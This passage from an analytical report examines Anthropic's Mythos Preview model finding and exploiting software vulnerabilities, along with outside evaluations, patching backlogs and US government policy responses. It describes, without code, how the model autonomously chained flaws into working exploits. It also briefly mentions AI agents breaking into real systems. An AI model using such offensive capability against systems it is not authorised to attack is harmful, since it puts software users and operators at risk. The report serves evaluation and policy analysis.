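The ten hijacks were in ten separate programs, all fully patched. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. If both had been equally likely to achieve a hijack, the chance that Mythos Preview would have achieved all ten is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The rate was still low, at one hijack for every 700 entry points, but each entry point was tried only once, and more attempts would probably have raised it.

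In the same period, CyberGym scores improved moderately, while Anthropic's models went from almost never succeeding on the exploit tests to succeeding most of the time. This is probably because CyberGym only requires a model to trigger a known flaw, which Opus 4.6 could often do already. The new ability was turning a flaw into a working attack, which Anthropic's standard benchmarks did not measure well. The company says it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and attributes the improvement to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. By September 2026, Anthropic was using both the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests as benchmarks and reporting the results in its system cards.

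### A 27-year-old flaw and what it cost to find

The best-known discovery was in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and often runs firewalls and other core internet equipment. Computers on the internet split data into numbered pieces, and the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a more efficient form of this message, which lets the receiver report separate ranges of data. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between those ranges.

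Mythos Preview found two mistakes in OpenBSD's code that were harmless separately. The code did not fully check the ranges in an incoming message, and its comparisons of very large numbers could give contradictory answers. Together, these mistakes let a malicious message create a situation the programmers had assumed was impossible. The system then tried to add an entry to a list it had just emptied, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could crash it repeatedly, though the flaw did not let them take it over. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

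The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues are careful to add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. They had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. If each run costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of finding the flaw, the expected cost of finding it is

$$E[\text{cost}] = \frac{c}{p}.$$

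At about $20 a run and one success in a thousand runs, the expected cost of a success is $20,000, or 400 times the cost of the successful run. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. The 95% interval for the probability of success is about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, which would put the expected cost between $3,600 and $800,000. The formula also treats all runs as alike, although the copies were looking at different files.

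However, $20,000 overstates the average cost of finding a flaw, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. The average is a few hundred dollars per finding. That figure is more relevant to an attacker who would accept any weakness, though most of the findings were less serious than the famous one. None of these figures includes the time people spent checking the reports. Even $20,000 is a small sum for a government or a criminal group, so the result is not harmless at that cost.

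Age is also a poor guide to how dangerous a flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. However, Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much more serious. With no human help after the initial request, Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server. This exploit was easier to write than most because the usual protections didn't apply to that piece of code.

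### What outsiders could check

When Anthropic published these examples, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic kept the rest secret because publishing them would have helped attackers. Outside readers could therefore inspect a few detailed cases, but not the thousands more that Anthropic claimed to have found.

Anthropic published 15 hashes to make itself accountable for some of the secret findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string and check whether it matches. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string or produce a different document that gives the same string. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developer.

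A matching hash would prove that Anthropic had a particular document in April, but not that the document described a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues note that the files "could be empty". Readers can check the contents once the company publishes them. On 17 July 2026, the post still displayed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. For flaws that Anthropic had reported by the day of the post, the deadline for publication was 20 August.

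Anthropic has published flaws that probably correspond to some of the 15. In April it described an error in unnamed software for running virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. AWS (2026) later thanked Anthropic for reporting a similar flaw in its Firecracker software, which affected only an optional feature and none of Amazon's own services. Other published flaws, in the FreeBSD and Linux operating systems and the cryptography library Botan, also resemble Anthropic's April descriptions. But Anthropic does not appear to have said which of its April hashes correspond to these flaws, so no match is confirmed.

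In May the company started a larger public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November. The document behind each entry includes technical details and severity ratings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, anyone can download its document and verify the hash. The ledger uses a longer type of hash than the April post, so readers cannot compare its entries directly with the original 15.

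The other evidence for the secret findings came from the contractors, who had reviewed 198 reports by April. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. For a sample of 198, the usual 95% interval around 89% is about 84% to 93%, so chance is a small concern. The larger concern is that Anthropic sent its most serious findings for review first, and those may not have been typical.

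The overall agreement has held up. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had rated 1,868 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) reports 88.0% exact agreement. Agreement was 96% for findings that the models rated high, but only 56% for those they rated critical. The firms agreed on 170 of the 302 critical findings and lowered most of the others to high. The estimate of a thousand critical flaws was therefore less secure than the earlier 89% suggested, while the estimate for high-severity flaws looks sound.

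Maintainers were more sceptical than the contractors. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared the severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers apply rules specific to their own project and know which parts of the code an attacker can reach. They might also have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, so the true share may be between the two figures.

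There is less doubt that the flaws exist. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2% of them, although Anthropic includes in that figure duplicates and real errors that maintainers do not plan to fix. The rate was too high for most of the April total to have been false.

### What the assessment left untested

Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, but not how often it would succeed against a target someone else had picked. Their nearest figure comes from a test in which they gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws and let it choose those that looked exploitable. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system may not have that choice. The flaws were also N-days, meaning they had already been disclosed,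 and the two examples the researchers published need a permission that is switched off on most well-secured machines.

Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the model had found many flaws that someone could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them. In nearly a dozen examples, it did combine several flaws to give a person with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. Mythos Preview also failed to turn the flaw in the virtual machine software into a working exploit.

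All of this work took place offline, on software that the researchers ran themselves. A real intruder has to find a way into a network and move through it unnoticed, usually without the source code for everything on it. Anthropic's tests also had no defenders watching for attacks or responding to them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a large improvement on multi-step attacks, but those tests had no defenders either.

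Anthropic also claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The April assessment did not test the model against human experts. It cited professional testers' opinion that they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits the model wrote in hours. That is plausible evidence of speed, but it is too weak to rank the model against the whole profession.

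### The decision to limit access

On the same day as the assessment, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

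The decision to limit Mythos Preview's release followed directly from the change between March and April. While models could find flaws but seldom exploit them, wide access seemed to favour defenders. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) confirms that the model's ability to build exploits, especially by combining flaws into a complete attack, was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The repeated Firefox test contributed to the decision by showing how much the new model had improved on the old one, and the zero-days contributed by showing that the ability extended to current, fully patched software.

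This evidence was enough to justify a delay, even though nobody had tested the model against a defended network, because a criminal group could use the model only to write exploits and supply the other steps of an attack. If Anthropic had overestimated the danger, many legitimate users had to wait unnecessarily. Releasing the model could have let attackers search for the same flaws before maintainers had fixed them, if the danger was real. However, almost all of the findings were secret, so the public had to trust a company with a commercial interest in its model looking powerful.

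A delay is useful only if defenders can use it, and Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations if they met the company's security requirements. In October, the company moved the members into a broader scheme with three levels of access, to which security professionals could apply.

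Patching has been slow. By 2 November, seven months after the announcement, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Most of the flaws were apparently still open to anyone else who could find them. Even when a patch exists, it protects only the people who install it. The reported and patched totals cover flaws found by all of Anthropic's models and leave out much of the partners' work on their own products.

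## Outside checks of the Mythos claims

Anthropic had claimed a leap in two abilities, finding software flaws and exploiting them, and had tested Mythos Preview mainly against its own earlier models. Over the following months, researchers, security companies and open-source maintainers made their own comparisons. The evidence for a leap in exploiting flaws held up well. The claimed leap in finding them was more disputed, because cheaper tools were already finding serious flaws in the same kinds of software.

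### A clear advance in writing exploits

The broadest check is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into one index. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a score in April 2026 that the trend predicted for around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

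The 90% interval for each model's lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Both models were therefore very probably ahead, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

Some early comparisons had found hardly any gap, partly because some testers had an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April was much stronger. It completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the early version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

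Several of the benchmarks that people compared first were saturated, which added to the confusion. A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, estimates that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. The gap became visible once testers had harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym.

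The index relies partly on the developers' own results. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, a similar benchmark called ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks, and a set of 405 cryptocurrency programs that Anthropic assembled and scored. Other scores come from OpenAI's system cards. The number of attempts allowed also varies by benchmark, from one to sixteen, and Epoch AI had to read some values off published charts. But Epoch AI also had to leave out a result that favoured Mythos Preview, which was the only model to have completed AISI's industrial range. AISI runs its own tests, so Anthropic's scoring cannot explain the whole lead.

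Stanislav Fort, a prominent sceptic, largely agrees with the claims about exploitation. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) describes giving several cheap models a problem that Mythos Preview had solved in its FreeBSD exploit. The flaw gave the attacker room for about 300 bytes of data, but the full attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview had split the attack across 15 messages. The cheap models did not propose this, though some suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort did not test. He concludes that this sort of inventive step distinguishes a model like Mythos Preview. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing way to find flaws, so he had little reason to concede the point.

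### More recorded flaws, but also more searching

Discovery is harder to measure. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that tests only whether a model can find flaws in source code, so it counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities, many of which receive a standard identifier called a CVE. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical CVEs was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow, because a flaw often reaches the public record long after someone finds it. Anthropic likewise calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of what its models can do.

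The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Anthropic's usage credits paid for much of its partners' searching, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to that spending. An organisation that gets free use of a new tool and a public warning that attackers may soon have it will probably search its software harder. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if its users had searched as hard.

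The partners were impressed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified, compared with 22 from an earlier project with Opus 4.6. In Epoch AI's summary of the partners' reports, Mozilla ranked Mythos with elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Amazon Web Services considered it better than earlier models and used it to strengthen some of the company's best-tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks.

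Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes a trial of Mythos on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Cloudflare reported few false positives. Both Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. Defenders benefited from the model's skill at exploitation because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it could do.

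These reports are weak evidence of how much the model itself contributed. Palo Alto Networks was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits "other AI models" alongside Mythos Preview for its record number of fixes. Cloudflare wrote that a clean comparison with earlier models was difficult. Anthropic had also given the partners free credits and privileged access, and some partners sell security services, so they were not neutral. The rise from 22 to 271 flaws found in Firefox is also hard to interpret without knowing how much searching produced each figure.

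### What a larger budget does to the count

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect of spending can be. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws, and each run of a model has a probability $p$ of finding any particular one. After $n$ independent runs, the expected number of different flaws found is

$$F(n) = 200\,\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right].$$

Let $p$ be 1% for an older model and 2% for a newer one.

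| Number of runs | Older model (1%) | Newer model (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 flaws | 66 flaws |
| 200 | 173 flaws | 196 flaws |

The older model finds almost five times as many flaws with 200 runs as with 20. A company that made 20 runs with the older model and 200 with the newer one would see its count rise from 36 to 196, and might attribute the whole increase to the newer model. The newer model finds 1.8 times as many flaws as the older one when each gets 20 runs, but only 13% more when each gets 200, because by then both have found nearly all the flaws.

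The comparison also depends on price. If the newer model costs five times as much per run, the money for 20 of its runs would buy 100 runs of the older model, which would find 127 flaws instead of the newer model's 66. The order of the searches matters as well. If the older model has already made 200 runs and the maintainers have fixed everything it found, about 27 flaws remain, and 20 runs of the newer model would find only nine of them, even though it is twice as good.

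A fair comparison would give both models the same unrepaired copy of the code and the same budget, including the cost of checking their reports. Each model would need a scaffold that suits it, and the people who check the reports should not know which model wrote them. The testers would have to repeat the comparison at several budgets, since the ranking can change as spending rises. The example also treats all flaws as equally hard to find, but a better model may find some that an older one would miss however many runs it made.

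XBOW, an offensive security company, came closer to this than the partners did. According to The Decoder, XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, which missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. XBOW published its results as odds, roughly 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, or detection rates of about 92% and 88%. The rates differ less than the odds might suggest, but Mythos Preview still had about 30% fewer misses.

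When XBOW took estimated running costs into account, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice on the company's benchmarks. Giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. But Mythos Preview was the only model to find real flaws in the sandbox of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chromium browser, where earlier models had produced nothing but false positives. More runs of those earlier models might not have closed that gap. These mixed results make XBOW's advice to use several models seem reasonable, although the company builds its product on other firms' models and would benefit from that advice.

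Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that nobody could say how much better it was at discovery on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it produced fewer false positives and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. Those advantages could still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report. Epoch AI also denied that the claims were only hype, and expected wide access to such a model to force software makers to patch much faster.

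### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

Fort's main argument was about discovery. Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, he had published tests in which he gave cheap models the code behind some of the announcement's best-known examples. He showed eight models, most of them open-weight, the faulty FreeBSD function and explained where its input came from. All eight recognised the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model reconstructed the full chain of reasoning behind it, another reconstructed part of it, and one declared the code secure.

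One objection is that Fort had already done the searching for the models. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted searching a million lines of code with being handed the three lines that contain the bug. Fort acknowledges this limitation. He sometimes gave the models hints, and he calls their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he gave them no tools and no chance to run the code, which may have held them back.

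A follow-up test, suggested by a reader, revealed a more serious weakness. Fort showed six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. If a model reports a flaw in most of the code it reads, its reports don't help anyone find the real flaws. Even if the false-alarm rate on ordinary code were a tenth as high, checking a program with 10,000 functions would produce nearly 700 false alarms.

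Fort replies that a good system can narrow the search beforehand and filter out the false alarms afterwards. Cloudflare did get better results from narrow questions about particular functions than from a general request to find vulnerabilities. But in Anthropic's setup, Mythos Preview did the narrowing, searching and filtering itself. Fort's tests show that a cheap model can sometimes do the searching, but not whether it could do all three.

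In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claimed that AISLE's complete system matched Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, though not at exploiting them. As evidence, he cited how many new vulnerabilities each company was publicly credited with finding. Anthropic and AISLE were credited with three each in FreeBSD. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one, a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

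This is better evidence than the test on isolated code, because the maintainers had confirmed real flaws in complete programs. But Fort gives no budgets, and he admits that nobody outside Anthropic knows where the company had looked or what it had not yet disclosed. AISLE had also been searching such software since mid-2025, with its own security specialists and models from several developers. Its record supports the claim that defenders could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but does not show that a typical defender could, or that the models AISLE used were as good.

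Some press coverage did not distinguish finding flaws from exploiting them. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), a range of security tools already rivalled Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at finding and exploiting zero-days. One of its examples was AISLE's discovery of flaws in curl, a program for transferring data over networks. This is evidence that AISLE can find flaws, but Fort does not claim to match Mythos Preview at exploiting them.

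### One vulnerability in curl

The best-known sceptical verdict also comes from the curl project. Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and has an estimated 20 to 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview but never received access, and someone else eventually ran the model for him. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the resulting report, which covered about 178,000 lines of code.

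The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one, of low severity. It judged three to be false positives, since they described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth to be an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's summary counts all four rejected findings as false positives, which slightly overstates the model's errors. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any mistakes among those.

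Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", and he saw no sign that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He recognised that those tools were used first, when there were easier bugs to find. A better model may therefore find less if it is used later, as in the invented example.

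Many vulnerabilities remained in curl after Mythos Preview scanned it, so Epoch AI's suggestion that earlier tools had already found everything the model could have found cannot fully explain the scan's results. curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one release, and AISLE had reported six of them. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years. AISLE says it found the oldest one, which must have been in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. The model either missed it or did not recognise it as a vulnerability.

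That counts against the strongest claims for Mythos Preview, but the scan was only one attempt, by someone whose skill and budget Stenberg does not describe. More runs or better instructions might have found the others. A similar effort, presumably with OpenAI's models, did not do much better. Stenberg (2026) reports in the 12 June *Daniel's week* that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and submitted 22 issues. By then the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

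Stenberg is not neutral either. He sells support for curl and has worked on it for almost thirty years, so he has reasons to welcome a finding that its code is in good shape. The project has also used AISLE's tool since February 2026, according to AISLE. However, he publishes the flaws that others find, and in the same post he called AI tools significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser.

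### Vulnerability counts after May

Epoch AI's series ends in May, and no count across many vendors appears to extend it, but curl keeps detailed records. After the 18 vulnerabilities in June, curl's next release fixed nine. The exhausted maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July, so the drop doesn't mean that the flaws were running out. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) then announced 22 for the release of 14 October. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Curl had published 188 in its entire history up to May, including those from the first months of 2026.

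Stenberg dates the flood of good reports to about March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two months before anyone sent him its results, so the model should not be credited with this increase. By the autumn, every report that curl received involved AI to some extent, and AISLE alone had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities. If other projects had a similar experience, part of the jump at Epoch AI's 21 organisations would have happened without Mythos Preview. The curl figures are also hard to reconcile with a prediction by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, that defenders could "finally find them all".

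Anthropic's best and worst results on curl both came from its later work. In September, a researcher at the company used its new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects, to find curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. The memory error could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though only under conditions that Stenberg considers extremely difficult to meet. The scan reported in May had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so it missed this one unless the flaw entered the code later. This suggests that the single finding in May reflected the limits of that scan more than the limits of Anthropic's models, although the company does not seem to say which model OSS Scanner uses.

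In November, the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So the scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Epoch AI had expected Anthropic's models to save work by judging severity well, but here they did not. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference, but Stenberg still thought the reports claimed vulnerabilities far too readily.

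The maintainers spend time on each report whether or not they accept it. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to submit low-severity and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too. Stenberg regrets giving them slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but says the maintainers could not keep up any other way.

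## What governments did after the Mythos announcement

Governments began to act on Anthropic's claims before outsiders had checked them. On 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had mostly opposed AI regulation, signed an order on voluntary government tests of the most capable models.

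### Warnings to the banks

The bank meeting was private. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo based on press accounts, the officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models and were protecting their systems. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's abilities with the US government, and the law firm infers that those discussions led to the meeting. The timing supports this inference, since it would be hard to assemble so many chief executives within hours of a blog post. Officials therefore probably knew more than the public did, though they have not published what they had seen.

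The memo advises companies to install patches faster, check their software suppliers, restrict access to their systems and get better at detecting intruders. The firm concedes that none of this advice is new. A bank that followed it would be safer even if Anthropic had exaggerated, so officials needed little proof to issue such a warning.

Other countries also concentrated on defences. S&P Global (2026) reported that by 11 May, regulators in the UK and the EU had held their own discussions with bank executives. Germany's banking association was in continuous contact with the finance ministry, the financial regulator and the central bank. The UK government wrote an open letter to businesses, and Japan's financial authorities formed a working group with banks. The International Monetary Fund warned of AI-powered threats to the global banking system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s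 Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026).

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, went further than telling banks to patch faster, with a spokesperson telling S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate". Currently, whoever finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it, which works only if maintainers can keep up with the reports. Curl's maintainers stopped accepting reports for a month, which suggests that ENISA was right to worry.

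Some bankers were calmer. The chief executive of BNY Mellon called the model an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", and JPMorgan Chase's finance chief called it part of a long-running trend. Both had reason to reassure the investors they were speaking to, but security researchers made the same point. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of AI-powered attacks more than a year earlier.

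### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The US government was already testing AI models before Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, which the Commerce Department announced in May 2026. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that the details later disappeared from the department's website.

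In the spring, the White House considered a stricter policy. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. A later draft was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, saying he disliked parts of the order and did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, adds that his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. On 2 June, Trump privately signed a scaled-back version with a 30-day limit.

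### What the order requires

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, covers weak defences in section 2 and AI models in section 3.

Most of the actions in section 2 were due within 30 days. It directed the bodies responsible for military and national security systems to prioritise cyber defence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real, and decide which patches should come first. Other provisions covered finding grant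 money for AI tools that detect flaws and hiring more security specialists.

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is above that threshold, after consulting other officials.

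A developer can then take three optional steps. It can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The order's text sets the limit at 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come months before a public release or, as with Mythos Preview, without one. If Anthropic had taken part in such a scheme in early 2026, the government could have had the model for up to a month before the Project Glasswing partners did. Some news reports, such as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), described the 30 days as a review before public release.

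Section 3 does not require a developer to delay or change a model that performs alarmingly well. Developers can refuse to take part without breaking any rule, and the section expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI's agreements with developers also cover biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

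### A framework nobody has published

The White House met its deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it with the government the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start.

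The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House also kept the framework private, although it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and the government does not seem to have released it or a list of participants since.

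Keeping the test questions secret reduces contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test's construct validity. They cannot tell whether the test gives a model enough time and tools, whether the targets have active defenders, or whether Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. The government could publish much of this information, and certainly the rules for taking part, without revealing the tasks.

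The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a second team could find technical errors even if both had the same sponsor.

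### The testing centre loses ground

CAISI had the most experience of testing models with developers, but the order does not mention it. The order mentions its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only in the list of officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the new assessments might build on CAISI's work. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI tests of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder saw business interests as well as safety concerns behind the proposal, because compulsory tests would favour large companies and might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

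The centre has instead become weaker. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

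In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press later found that CAISSI officials had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

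Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that the centre will gain influence and money. The move could also improve coordination, since the NSA has to consult the National Cyber Director about which models are covered. But Congress was already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing, so the planned move in October cannot be the original reason. The public now has less evidence from government tests than it might have expected after the alarm in April.

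### Stronger defences and tests of models

Trump added another voluntary scheme on 29 September, when six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord came after AI agents broke into real systems that summer, and it is mainly about whether companies can control their own models, whereas the June order is about what a model could do for an attacker. A company could therefore comply with the accord without giving the government early access to anything.

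The accord has more visible deadlines than the June tests. On 3 December officials met the signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they would also adopt minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee to review their compliance.

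| Measure | What it addresses | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with banks, from April | Defences of banks | Nobody |
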